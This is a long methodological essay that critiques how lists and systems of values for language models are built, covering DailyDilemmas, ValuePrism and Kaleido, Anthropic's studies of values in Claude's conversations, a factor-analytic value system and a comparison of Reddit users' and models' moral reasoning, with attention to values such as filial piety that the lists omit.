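Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 write the situations as well as the values in *DailyDilemmas*. They wanted dilemmas with no clear right answer, which ValuePrism's simple actions seldom provide. Their seeds were short descriptions of actions, such as "When you don't like a certain food, eating it," from Social Chemistry, a dataset drawn from Reddit forums.

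From this seed, GPT-4 wrote a dilemma about a guest whose friend has worked hard on a dish the guest dislikes. It then wrote a short story about what could go wrong if the guest ate the dish, and another about what could go wrong if the guest refused. It listed everyone affected and named the "fundamental human values" at stake for each person. Eating the dish involved the guest's respect for the friend's effort and the friend's care in cooking. Refusing it involved honesty and authenticity. Asking about other people was a good idea, since it should bring in values the decision-maker might overlook.

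Chiu and colleagues generated more than 50,000 dilemmas. They dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, which left 301 values. They then sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics and took 80 from each, for a final dataset of 1,360.

To make the list easier to interpret, they mapped the 301 values to five frameworks: the World Values Survey's two axes, moral foundations theory, Maslow's hierarchy of needs, Aristotle's virtues and the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions. They chose these frameworks partly because they appear often in the text used to train language models. That makes the mapping easier for a model, but it also means the list and the frameworks share a source.

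Many more of GPT-4's dilemmas involved the survival versus self-expression axis than the traditional versus secular-rational one, so it wrote more about well-being, personal expression and security than about religion and authority. Among the moral foundations, fairness had the largest share, at 35%, and purity had little. Truthfulness accounted for more than half of the values that matched one of Aristotle's virtues, and self-esteem for more than 40% of those that matched one of Maslow's needs.

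Chiu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reflect the preferences of English-speaking countries, where people emphasise self-expression more than people elsewhere do. Their World Values Survey figures show which subjects GPT-4 tended to write about, but are weak evidence of which values it favoured. A dilemma about losing one's job and one about living as one pleases both count towards the survival versus self-expression axis, although they belong to opposite ends of it. The researchers measured preferences separately, by having six models choose between the two actions in each dilemma, and all six favoured self-expression over survival.

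The shortage of purity entries is easier to interpret. There were some, so the problem is that purity, a moral foundation on which populations differ especially widely, has little weight.

### A cut-off of 100

Any cut-off on raw counts can delete a value that is common within a small group, even a cut-off as low as 100 in 50,000 dilemmas (0.2%). If 250 of the dilemmas concern observant Jewish families, and keeping the Sabbath matters in 90 of those, this cut-off deletes that value.

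More generally, let a group supply a share $s$ of the dilemmas, and let one of its values appear in a share $r$ of those. If nobody else mentions the value, it survives only if

$$50{,}000 \times s \times r \geq 100, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s \times r \geq 0.002.$$

Since $r$ can't be more than 1, a group that supplies less than 0.2% of the dilemmas can't get any value of its own onto the list, even one that appears in every one of its dilemmas.

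Inconsistent labels make this worse. If there were twice as many such dilemmas, 500, and the Sabbath mattered in 180 of them, the value should pass the cut-off. But if GPT-4 writes "keeping the Sabbath" in 95 and "Sabbath observance" in 85, the cut-off deletes both. Merging similar labels first would prevent this, but the published list suggests that Chiu and colleagues did not do much merging. "Judgement" and "judgment" have separate entries. So do "respect for law" (730 appearances), "lawfulness" (484), "rule of law" (264), "upholding law" (186), "upholding the law" (145), "upholding law and order" (132) and "respect for the law" (112). Respect for law is common enough that all seven labels passed the cut-off, but a rare value may be lost if it is split between just two.

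Some kind of cut-off is reasonable, because GPT-4 produced a great many labels and a researcher who wants to compare models needs enough dilemmas for each value to get a stable result. A cut-off is also supposed to remove noise, but this one did that badly. It kept "girlfriend" (102 appearances), "partner" (754) and "resentment" (103), none of which is a value in any normal sense. How often a label appears doesn't show whether it is meaningful or noise.

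About 200 of the 301 entries have fewer than 830 appearances. These include "family unity" (430), "respect for tradition" (342) and "family harmony" (110), but none clearly refers to parents, elders or religion. "Observance" just passed the cut-off with 104 appearances, but in the dilemma about the disliked dish, GPT-4 gave it as the value of the other guests, explaining that they "witness your behavior and may be influenced by it". An auditor who read only the labels could easily take entries like this one as evidence that the list covers religious observance.

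### The comparison with Reddit

Chiu and colleagues checked their dataset against 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A program found the three dilemmas in the dataset most similar to each post, and the authors judged about half of these 90 matches to be really similar. The test was easy to pass, since a dilemma needed to meet only one of four criteria, such as describing a similar conflict or telling a similar story from another person's side. In one post, a father of two said his wife wanted him to give up his fortnightly game of Dungeons & Dragons. Both annotators accepted a dilemma about a video-game player with a new girlfriend as a match, and one also accepted a dilemma about a single parent with two jobs and a troubled child.

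The team checked the values themselves on only five posts, chosen because their dilemmas matched well. On average, 60% of GPT-4's values for those dilemmas, or words related to them, appeared in the post's top comments. This again measures precision. To find omissions, the team would have had to start from the values in the comments and look for each one in GPT-4's list.

The comparison is useful evidence that GPT-4 writes about conflicts that Reddit users recognise. It couldn't have shown much about anyone else, because the seeds also came from Reddit. Chiu and colleagues say that their validation data mostly represents Western viewpoints and may not settle concerns about cultural inclusiveness. They understandably avoided hiring outside annotators because some of the dilemmas might upset people, but this meant that nobody from another culture looked at the list.

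### The model or its source material

The skews in DailyDilemmas could come from GPT-4 or from the English-language posts its seeds are based on. The source matters because a newer model would help with skews from GPT-4 but do little about skews from the posts.

The seeds clearly have some effect. They began as actions that Reddit users wrote about, and Chiu and colleagues kept those on which the community was likely to disagree. Expected agreement was about 50% for some and between 75% and 90% for others. This is a sensible way to find dilemmas, but it removes anything that nearly all Reddit users would approve of or condemn. A practice that is a serious dilemma in Lagos or Hanoi won't become a seed if Reddit users consider it obviously wrong. ValuePrism similarly depends on what Delphi's users thought to type.

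GPT-4 also made choices that the seeds didn't dictate. It could have named filial duty when writing about the birthday call in ValuePrism, but it wrote about happiness and appreciation. In the example DailyDilemmas gives for its religion and tradition topic, the reader is a parent who believes in letting children choose their own beliefs, and whose spouse has become very religious and wants to take the children to church every Sunday. Chiu and colleagues also attribute the large share of truthfulness to the model, since developers train models to be honest.

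These few examples suggest, but don't establish, that roughly speaking, the seeds largely determine the subjects, while GPT-4 determines whose point of view a dilemma takes and what the values are called. Testing this would require giving several models the same seeds, and giving one model seeds from several societies. Chiu and colleagues tried other models, including Llama-2-70B, but found that none could follow the instructions well enough. Current models probably can, and the experiment should now be fairly cheap, since generating all of ValuePrism with GPT-4 cost $1,043.80.

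### How later studies inherit the lists

The gaps in these datasets would matter less if researchers had stopped using them. Instead, both lists have become instruments for measuring other things.

ValuePrism's influence comes mostly through Kaleido, which is small, open and convenient. Kaleido was trained partly to judge whether a value is relevant to a situation. The correct answer was "yes" for values that GPT-4 had listed for that situation and "no" for values taken from other situations. As Sorensen and colleagues explain, this trains Kaleido to predict what GPT-4 would have listed, which isn't quite the same as what people consider relevant. They found that its scores correlated fairly weakly (0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size) with the share of people who found each entry relevant.

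*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses Kaleido to extract values from the justifications that people and models give for their moral judgments. The paper correctly describes Kaleido as "extensively validated with human annotations", but the annotators had mostly judged lists of values for short descriptions of actions. Their judgments don't show how many values Kaleido would miss in a paragraph written to defend an opinion, which is the kind of text the study needed it to analyze.

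They also set Kaleido to output only values, not rights or duties. ValuePrism has three times as many distinct duties as values, and the duties include much of its content on family obligation. One of the dataset's largest groups of similar entries, with 83 members, is about duty and responsibility towards family. Kaleido may express some of the same ideas as values, such as "family bonds", but a study that omits duties starts with a narrower vocabulary than the one the annotators checked.

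The 301 values from DailyDilemmas have been used in a similar way, starting in the original paper. Chiu and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo match them to the principles in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, to test whether each company's model followed that company's principles. One of Anthropic's principles at the time was to prefer responses that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The results for that principle list freedom as the only supporting value, with authority and conformity opposing it, so the score leaves out equality and brotherhood.

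*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) uses the 301 values as a closed list. It compares the values that a model favours in short answers with those it favours in long ones, and represents each set of preferences as 301 numbers, one for each value, including one for "girlfriend". GPT-4o read the arguments in the long answers and assigned values to them from the list. An argument that appealed to anything else had to go under the nearest entry or under none.

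Nair and Wang also applied the list to 63 questions from an American opinion survey, on subjects such as crime, automation and gun ownership, although the list wasn't designed for them. They found that models' preferences were less consistent on these questions than on everyday dilemmas. The models may well be less consistent about politics. The list may also fit political arguments badly because it was built from quarrels between friends, spouses and colleagues. In that case, GPT-4o may have had to choose among several poor matches and not always chosen the same one.

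## Lists extracted from what models say

Researchers can also extract values from a model's answers to ordinary requests. Users supply the situations, so the list depends less on what a researcher or a Reddit forum finds interesting. But the list records the values a model expresses, and covers human values only to the extent that users bring them up and the model responds to them.

### One week of conversations with Claude

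The best-known list of this kind comes from Huang and colleagues at Anthropic. They started with 700,000 conversations between users and the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in February 2025. Of these, 91% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale, from purely objective (asking for the capital of France) to purely subjective (asking whether to change careers). The researchers kept the 308,210 conversations in the two more subjective levels.

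Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the values in Claude's side of each conversation, using one to four words per value. It found 4.0 per conversation on average and 3,307 distinct values in all. Clustering reduced these to 266 groups, then 26, then five.

| Top-level group | Share of all mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | efficiency, quality, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | rigour, logic, learning |
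| Social | 21.4% | relationships, community, cultural diversity |
| Protective | 13.9% | safety, security, ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | growth, authenticity, self-expression |

More than half of the mentions are of practical or epistemic values, and few of the human frameworks the team examined had epistemic values. One of the team's worked examples shows where such values come from. A user in a public collection of chatbot conversations wanted shorter titles for some plastic party decorations. The filter classed the conversation as subjective, and the extractor found four values in the chatbot's answers: "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence".

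Five values (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) account for nearly 24% of all mentions. About 2,480 others each appear less than 0.04% of the time, or in fewer than about 125 conversations. Together, these rare values could account for at most about a quarter of all mentions, roughly as many as the top five.

Filial piety is one of these rare values, and its count could be low for at least two reasons. Few users may have asked about their parents, or many may have asked and received answers that appealed to other values, such as healthy boundaries. To find out, one would have to count how many of Claude's answers in conversations about ageing parents appealed to filial piety. The published results don't allow this, because Anthropic's tool releases only grouped statistics to protect privacy, and the study did not break them down by language or country.

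Both the users and the model affect the counts. When Claude supported a value that a user had stated, it expressed the same value about 20% of the time. Claude 3 Opus, an older model that the team analysed separately, expressed helpfulness in 10.5% of conversations, compared with 24.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People used Opus for different tasks, including writing whole academic papers, but some differences remained within a single task. In creative writing, "authenticity" appeared in 8.9% of Opus's conversations and 2.3% of those in the main sample.

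### Two rules for counting values

Huang and colleagues conclude that Claude mostly expresses a few service values, while users express a wider range. The most common user value, authenticity, appears in only 3.8% of conversations. However, the team let the extractor infer Claude's values but, to protect privacy, did not let it infer users' values.

They also ran a version that counted only the values Claude stated outright, which makes a fairer comparison possible.

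| Value | Claude showed or stated it | Claude stated it outright |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 2.5% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 0.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 3.7% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 3.1% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 4.0% |

Under the stricter rule, Claude's most common value is thoroughness at 4.0%, close to the users' 3.8% for authenticity. Part of the drop comes from an instruction to ignore the politeness and professionalism that people expect of any assistant, but most of the apparent difference between Claude and its users seems to come from the counting rule.

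The stricter rule also misses much of what users care about. The extractor found no stated user value in 54.9% of conversations. A separate prompt, which considered values that the user "expresses or strongly implies", found none in only 35.7%. So in about 19% of conversations, or 59,000, the user apparently implied a value without stating one. A user who turned down a job in Toronto to live with their mother could easily be in this group. If people in some cultures tend to state their values less directly, the rule will miss more of theirs.

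Users don't necessarily hold the values they state. "Authenticity" came up most often when the task was writing marketing content, writing fiction or preparing career materials. A person who wants an advertisement to sound authentic may not care much about authenticity otherwise. The 2,483 user values in the study are therefore a poor substitute for a survey of what Claude's users value.

Another worked example shows that a value can be prominent in a conversation but missing from the list of model values. A user asked a chatbot to prove that currency trading is haram (forbidden under Islamic law). The chatbot replied that scholars disagree, summarised their reasons, and recommended asking a scholar. The extractor labelled the chatbot's values as "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise", and the user's as "religious conviction" and "Islamic law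 adherence".

Both sets of labels are reasonable, but a taxonomy of model values built from conversations like this one gains four entries about how to discuss a religion and none about practising it. The believer's reasons, such as avoiding interest and gambling, come up in the conversation but appear in neither set.

### The match with Schwartz and Rokeach

In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues wrote that all of Schwartz's and Rokeach's values "seem to have an equivalent" in their taxonomy. In the version published at a conference later in 2025, they dropped "seem" and stated that all of the values have an equivalent. Both versions use the same example, in which Schwartz's stimulation corresponds to groups such as "Intellectual curiosity and exploration" and "Playfulness and humor".

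This example matches stimulation with intellectual curiosity only loosely. In Schwartz's theory, stimulation means wanting an exciting life with new experiences. Someone who wants to go paragliding might not see a model's curiosity about tax law as the same value. With 3,307 entries in the taxonomy, it would be surprising if any of the 46 broad values (Schwartz's ten and Rokeach's 36) had no similar entry. So the claim is probably true in a weak sense, but we can't infer much from it about the specific values people hold. The taxonomy covers filial piety better than Schwartz's list does.

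Huang and colleagues also did more than most to check for omissions. Reviewers read 80 conversations, thought of the values they would have named themselves, and checked whether Claude's labels covered them. They approved the labels for Claude's values in 79 of the 80 conversations (98.8%). The team acknowledges as a limitation that it did not measure how often reviewers agreed with one another.

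Eighty conversations are enough to check common values but far too few for rare ones. A value that appears in 0.04% of conversations would turn up an average of 0.03 times in 80. If the extractor missed filial piety half the time, the reviewers would almost certainly not see a case.

Claude was also judging its own conversations. The team warns that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness because its training emphasised it, but adds that Claude may understand the principles behind its answers better than another model would. Having several companies' models label the same public conversations could show which effect is larger.

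### More languages but the same list

Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, covers 309,815 subjective conversations, spread equally over three newer Claude models and the 20 languages people use most on the service. Each language has about 15,500 conversations, enough to study values that would be too rare to notice in a sample dominated by English.

Anthropic's team merged similar values by hand, reducing the 3,307 from 2025 to 339, rather than extracting a new list. A merged list's length depends heavily on who merges it and how. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* asked a model to merge only highly similar labels in a list of 3,302, which left 2,940. Each of Anthropic's 339 entries combines nearly ten original labels on average, so filial piety probably shares an entry with other family values.

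Claude then marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation. The team adjusted for each conversation's task, topic and user values to compare how Claude responds to similar requests in different languages. They then used a statistical procedure to find values that tend to appear together and summarise them as four axes.

| Axis | Language leaning most to the first side | Language leaning most to the second side |
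|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigor | Hindi, then Arabic | English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Languages differed most on warmth versus rigor and on candor versus execution (producing a polished and confident result). Anthropic points out that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different ideas of how good it is. Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how many of them are desirable. Its constitution for Claude doesn't specify how values should vary between languages, and it thinks deciding this would require understanding what speakers of those languages want.

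The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the conversations come from two weeks in May 2026 and that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, did the labelling. The four axes account for about 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments. That is a respectable figure for so many yes-or-no labels, since any four axes would capture only about 1.2% if all 339 were unrelated and varied equally. Still, most of the variation is left undescribed, and most of the 339 values contribute little to any axis.

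The axes also describe an answer's manner more than its purpose. Two answers could be equally warm and give opposite advice about leaving an ageing mother. Warmth, brevity and polish are the sort of qualities that make people prefer one answer to another, so the result resembles a preference taxonomy, which lists such qualities.

### What a closed list cannot find

The follow-up greatly improved the sample of languages, but its list of values came from a single week in 2025. Adding Hindi and Arabic conversations therefore provides more data about the values already on the list but can't add new ones.

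Suppose that 3% of the Hindi conversations, or about 465, involve *izzat*, a family's honour in the eyes of others, and that the 2025 list has no entry for it. An extractor free to name any value would probably produce "family honour" many times. A labeller answering 339 yes-or-no questions would mark the nearest entries, perhaps "respect", or mark nothing. The results might then show that Claude expresses slightly more respect in Hindi, and readers would not learn about *izzat*.

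Such a value could easily be missing in 2025. The team didn't restrict that year's sample to English, but the extractor had to express everything in a few English words. If Hindi made up 1% of the sample, the same rate would have produced about 90 mentions. The extractor might have labelled some "family honour" and others "family reputation" or "social standing", and the privacy rule could have deleted the rarest of these labels.

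An unlisted value can also distort the results for listed ones. The adjustment for users' values works only if the labels capture those values. If Hindi speakers often raise *izzat* and Claude answers more gently as a result, the study could attribute the gentleness to the language of the conversation.

The Decoder reports that the team tested for language bias using 800 conversations translated into eight languages. This test can show whether the labeller gives the same content different labels in, say, Arabic and English, but it can't detect a value with no label, because that value would be missing in every language. Repeating the open extraction separately for each language would address this directly by showing which new values appear.

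This doesn't invalidate the language differences. A fixed list is a sensible way to compare models or languages, since the same questions have to apply to every conversation, but it can't show whether those questions were the right ones for Hindi speakers.

### Value systems built from differences between models

Anthropic's axes came from differences between conversations. Other researchers have looked for structure in the differences between models, much as psychologists group the value words in a dictionary by how people rate them. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with 33 models in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*.

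The source text came from four earlier projects, and most of it was answers that models had given to questions about values or safety. A model broke the answers into short statements, such as "Belief in following one's heart and pursuing joyful projects". Kaleido, the model trained on GPT-4's lists to name values, then named the values behind each statement. These values, combined with words from an earlier value list, gave 1,183 distinct candidates.

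The team removed duplicates by comparing the candidates' wording and embeddings. When two overlapped, they kept the one that occurred more often, reasoning that frequent values matter more. This left 123 values. The rule tends to favour general words over specific ones, so "filial piety" would probably be dropped in favour of "family" or "respect" if the program judged them similar enough.

Because 33 models are too few for a statistical analysis of 123 values, the team next gave each model 21 different instructions, which produced 693 combinations of model and instruction. One instruction was the neutral "You are a helpful assistant." The others told the model to answer as an assistant that desires a particular thing, such as an exciting life or protecting its public image. A model also wrote one question for each value, phrased as a user's request for advice. Every model answered all 123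 questions under each instruction, and another model scored the answers on every value.

The result is a grid $X$ with 693 rows and 123 columns. The team analysed it with principal component analysis, which starts by looking for the weighted combination of values that varies most from row to row:

$$w_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert w \rVert = 1} \operatorname{Var}(Xw)$$

It then finds the combination that varies most while being uncorrelated with the one before, and so on. The analyst decides how many combinations to keep. Here the variation dropped off after five or six, and the team kept five.

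| Factor | Values in it | Strongest values | Reliability (Cronbach's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | 43 | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.957 |
| Risk-taking | 24 | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.919 |
| Rule-following | 15 | realism, order, responsibility | 0.842 |
| Self-competence | 6 | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.761 |
| Rationality | 4 | objectivity, evidence-based, logic | 0.722 |

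Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the values within a factor rise and fall together, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The team reached that threshold partly by removing values that didn't fit clearly into any factor. The five factors contain 92 of the 123 values, so this step excluded 31.

None of the 92 entries mentions family, parents, religion or loyalty. "Tradition" appears under risk-taking with a negative sign (−0.447), alongside stability, comfort and safety, so this system would classify a person who fasts for Ramadan mainly as risk-averse.

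### How good the coverage is

Ye and colleagues argue that their 123 values are comprehensive. In 512 real chatbot conversations, they found that each one involved at least six of the values and 47.6 on average, whereas Schwartz's ten values applied to only 93% of the conversations. But this test measures only whether each conversation gets a label, so a list containing only "goodness", one of the 123, might do quite well without being comprehensive.

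The conversations also came from four categories: descriptions of characters, business strategy, toxic behaviour towards different identities, and short sentences for job roles. Family obligations would seldom come up in any of them. All the work was in English, which the team acknowledges as a limitation.

They also cite the crowdworkers' ratings of ValuePrism, including the 0.35% rate of missing values, as evidence about Kaleido. But those workers rated GPT-4's lists, so the figure doesn't measure how many values Kaleido misses.

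One of the four sources was ValueLex, a value system for language models that Biedma and colleagues published in 2024. They gave more than 30 models prompts such as "List the words that most accurately represent your value system" and grouped the answers into three dimensions: competence, character and integrity.

Ye and colleagues criticise this method because people who describe their own values tend to give answers that sound good and overlook some of the values they hold, and models' descriptions of themselves are unreliable too. When the team compared ValueLex's words with Schwartz's ten values, they found no close enough match for achievement, self-direction or hedonism, though their own advice questions brought out all three.

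Indirect questions have that advantage, but the direct question produced by far the most varied vocabulary. With it, ValueLex collected 745 distinct words from the roughly 5,150 that the models named. Kaleido produced only 330 to 395 distinct words from each of the other three sources, despite assigning more than 122,000 labels in total. ValueLex's words make up 63% of the 1,183 candidates. Each method apparently misses things that the other finds, which is a reason to combine them, as Ye and colleagues did before cutting the list to 123.

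### Why agreement produces no factor

A statistical value system can omit a value that is on the initial list and that every model holds strongly, because principal component analysis picks up only differences between the models' scores. Here are invented scores for four models on four values.

| | Honesty | Adventure | Stability | Filial piety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
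| Model B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Model D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.0725 | 0.0725 | 0 |

Adventure and stability move in opposite directions, so they form a single factor, which accounts for all the variation in the table. Honesty and filial piety get no weight because their scores don't vary between models, although all four models score very high on honesty and low on filial piety. The lack of a factor for a value could therefore mean that the models all hold it or all neglect it.

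Real scores always vary a little, if only through measurement error. Analysts often rescale each value's scores so that all values vary equally, which means even small variations can count. But if a value's variation is mostly noise, it won't correlate reliably with anything else. The value is then weakly linked to every factor, and a researcher who wants clear factors removes it.

If a researcher adds a fifth row for Model A with an instruction to care above all about looking after its parents, and that row scores 0.9 on filial piety, the variance of the column rises from 0 to about 0.08. Filial piety can then contribute to a factor. The four original models have not changed, so the difference is due only to the researcher having thought of the instruction.

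Of the 20 instructions to desire something that Ye and colleagues used, 19 come from the nineteen values in Schwartz's refined theory, and the last concerns animal welfare. So 660 of the 693 rows come from a model that had been told what to value, nearly always in Schwartz's terms. The team had good reasons for this choice, since earlier research had validated the instructions and people often give models a role to play. But the instructions guarantee plenty of variation along Schwartz's values, while any variation in other values is accidental.

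It also makes the comparison with Schwartz hard to interpret. The team found that social responsibility correlates with benevolence at 0.645, self-competence with achievement at 0.655, and risk-taking with security at −0.779. They take this as a sign that models partly resemble people. The instructions could produce much of this pattern, since a model told to desire safety will presumably avoid recommending risks.

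Rationality is the exception, because it has no correlation above 0.5 with any of Schwartz's values. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a difference between models and people. But by the same standard, their system misses three of Schwartz's ten values, because power, hedonism and universalism don't reach a correlation of 0.5 with any of the five factors. Power's strongest correlation is −0.351.

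The dimensions each study finds depend on what varied in its data. ValueLex compared models under different sampling settings, which control how random their answers are, and found three dimensions. Ye and colleagues compared models under different instructions and found five. Anthropic compared conversations in 20 languages and found four, of which only candor and rigor have much in common with anything in the other two systems. Treating any of these systems as the set of values that language models have would be a mistake.

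### When a system for models has to describe people

The researchers can answer complaints about missing human values by saying that they set out to describe language models, whose values need not have the same structure as a person's. Huang and colleagues make this argument when they suggest that a model's score for "valuing hedonism" probably means little. Ye and colleagues similarly note that psychologists validated Schwartz's theory on people.

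This is a good reply for some purposes. A company that wants to know whether a new model is more cautious than the last one needs to measure values on which models differ, and filial piety may be useless for that. Ye and colleagues also show that their five factors have some practical value. A simple classifier using models' scores on these factors identified the safer of two models 87% of the time, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four broad groups and 74% for his ten values, although the margins of error overlap.

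Their test of how well each system fits the scores is less convincing. On a common index where researchers usually look for at least 0.90, the five factors score 0.68 and Schwartz's ten values score 0.23, so neither fits well. On another index, where lower is better, the five factors do slightly worse than Schwartz's values (0.12 against 0.11). The comparison also favored the five factors, because the team derived them from half of the scores but assigned the same 123 values to Schwartz's headings by similarity of wording.

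The reply stops working when a system built for models becomes a target for training. This happens in the same paper. In their alignment test, the team used data on which answers people preferred to work out a target score for each value. They chose the score that was as close as possible to the preferred answers and as far as possible from the rejected ones. They then trained a model by reinforcement learning to minimise the average distance

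$$\lvert x^* - M(p, r) \rvert$$

where $x^*$ is the set of target scores and $M(p, r)$ is the set of scores that an evaluator gives to the model's answer $r$ to a prompt $p$. The model trained on the five factors scored −1.26 on harmlessness and 2.16 on helpfulness, compared with −1.40 and 2.13 for one trained in the same way on Schwartz's ten values.

These improvements are modest, and they come from measures of whether people find answers helpful and harmless overall. Those measures can't show whether the five factors include what a particular population values. Ye and colleagues describe the target as representing desired human values, so at this point the system does have to describe people, but it can represent duty to one's parents only as part of something broader.

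Four of the factors have a target of 1.0, the maximum, and risk-taking has −1.0, the minimum. But the risk-taking factor also includes autonomy, creativity and freedom of speech, while tradition and conformity count against it. Depending on how the evaluator interprets "risk-taking", the training could discourage much besides recklessness. With Schwartz's values, the procedure set a target of 1.0 for conformity and 0.1 for tradition. Its targets for two of the ten values also differed sharply from earlier hand-written ones, with hedonism at 1.0 instead of 0 and achievement at 0 instead of 1.0.

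A value system built for models also can't be used to compare models with people unless people have scores on it too. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares the two by placing World Values Survey respondents and language models in the same ten-value Schwartz space. Doing the same with Ye and colleagues' factors would first require measuring how people score on them, and the same factor structure might not appear among people.

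Researchers also can't use human frameworks as the standard only when it suits them. Ye and colleagues object that ValueLex lacks three of Schwartz's values and that the relationships between its values contradict Schwartz's circle. Neither is necessarily a defect if models have a value structure of their own. If both are defects, the lack of any family or religious value among the 92 deserves the same scrutiny.

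The reply is weakest when developers use a list of the values current models express to write training data for the next models. Suppose filial piety rarely appears as a value in current models' responses because it rarely did in their training data. An accurate list of those models' values would give it little or no weight. Developers who wrote training examples from that list would produce few or none about filial piety, so it would be even less likely to appear in the next models' responses.

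## Values in people's writing compared with values in models' writing

In chatbot conversations, a value can be rare because users seldom bring it up. Giving people and models the same task rules out that explanation. If both have judged the same dilemma or read the same story, any difference in the values found in their writing comes from the writers, their instructions, or the extractor used to identify the values.

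### The same dilemmas, judged by Reddit users and models

Russo and colleagues took their dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour in personal conflicts. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. Because models are trained on a lot of Reddit text, the team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post as a neutral summary, then asked it three times whether the summary seemed to come from the forum. They kept the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never attributed to the forum, each with 32 comments, for a total of 51,776 human judgments. In one dilemma, a 15-year-old boy whose mother has died questions his father so insistently about meeting friends that they quarrel.

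Each comment gives a verdict and a reason. Ten models from 2024 and early 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen, answered each dilemma as many times as people had. Kaleido, the small model trained on GPT-4's value lists, then labeled the values in both the people's and the models' reasons.

Kaleido produced 3,783 different expressions, many of them too specific to be useful, such as "emotional well-being of Michael". The team clustered these into 73 groups, had GPT-4o-mini name each group, and asked five annotators to correct the result, which left 60 values. The clusters weren't very distinct, as the best arrangement had a silhouette score of only 0.09, where a score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate and a score near 0 means they overlap. The boundaries between the 60 values therefore depend a good deal on the annotators' judgment, although four of the five proposed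 the same final list.

The list includes family, loyalty, tradition and conformity, as well as "child welfare" and "parental responsibility". It has nothing about what children owe their parents, so the boy's worry about his father would have to go under something like "care" or "family". It also has no entries for religious faith, purity or authority. Commenters may seldom have appealed to these values, or the clustering may have merged them into broader ones.

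| Value | Share of mentions in models' reasons | Share of mentions in people's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Each group's ten commonest values together | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values are the same in people's and models' writing. Models' writing mostly appeals to values that are also common in people's writing, but it does so much more often and rarely appeals to others. On this evidence, the two differ mainly in how often they appeal to each value.

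### Entropy as a measure of diversity

The share of the ten commonest values ignores how the other mentions are spread. Normalised entropy takes account of all of them. If a list has $K$ values and value $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the mentions, then

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

This is 1 when every value is equally common and 0 when only one appears. Here are invented shares for a list of four values.

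| | Autonomy | Honesty | Loyalty | Filial piety | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |
| Mostly autonomy | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.68 |
| Mostly filial piety | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 0.68 |
| No filial piety | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 0.79 |

Entropy measures how evenly a writer spreads mentions over the list, regardless of which values get them. Swapping the number of mentions of autonomy and filial piety doesn't change the score, and a writer who never mentions filial piety can score higher than one who mentions it 10% of the time. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular value is present.

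Russo and colleagues calculated entropy separately for each dilemma. The average was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and the gap was wider for dilemmas where people disagreed.

That looks modest next to 81.6% against 35.2%, but those shares pool all 1,618 dilemmas, whereas the entropy figures describe one dilemma at a time. The published shares are enough to put limits on the entropy of the pooled mentions: it must be between 0.90 and 0.97 for people and between 0.62 and 0.71 for models. The pooled gap is about twice as large as the gap within a dilemma, or more. People apparently draw on quite different values from one dilemma to the next, while models keep coming back to autonomy and care. (Some of this is an artefact, since 32 comments can't show 60 values in their true proportions.)

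The comparison is not entirely even. The comments on a dilemma come from many people, whereas each model answered the same question repeatedly, and one person doing that would also become repetitive. But when many users consult the same model, a crowd is arguably the right comparison. The commenters had also read the full post, while the models had only the summary, which may have omitted details that would prompt a remark about punctuality or property. The basic prompt also included an instruction to be an "impartial moral evaluator", which does not encourage a model to write like a Reddit user.

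### What the models underuse, and what a prompt can restore

Inclusivity ranks first in the team's list of values that people use more than models do. It is 41.1% more common in people's reasons than in models'. Convenience (19.1%), communication (15.8%) and protection (14.0%) come next.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the other results. The 50 values outside the models' top ten make up 18.4% of the models' mentions and about 65% of people's. On average, they should be about three and a half times as common in people's reasons, so the largest difference can't be as small as 41%. The team may have compared raw counts, which would explain the percentages if the models named at least two and a half times as many values overall. Four of the ten values in the ranking (protection, prosperity, emotionality and self-care) are also missing from the published list of 60, as is honesty,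 one of the most common values. The ranking is probably still a fair guide to which values English-speaking Reddit users bring up and models don't, but the sizes of the differences need checking.

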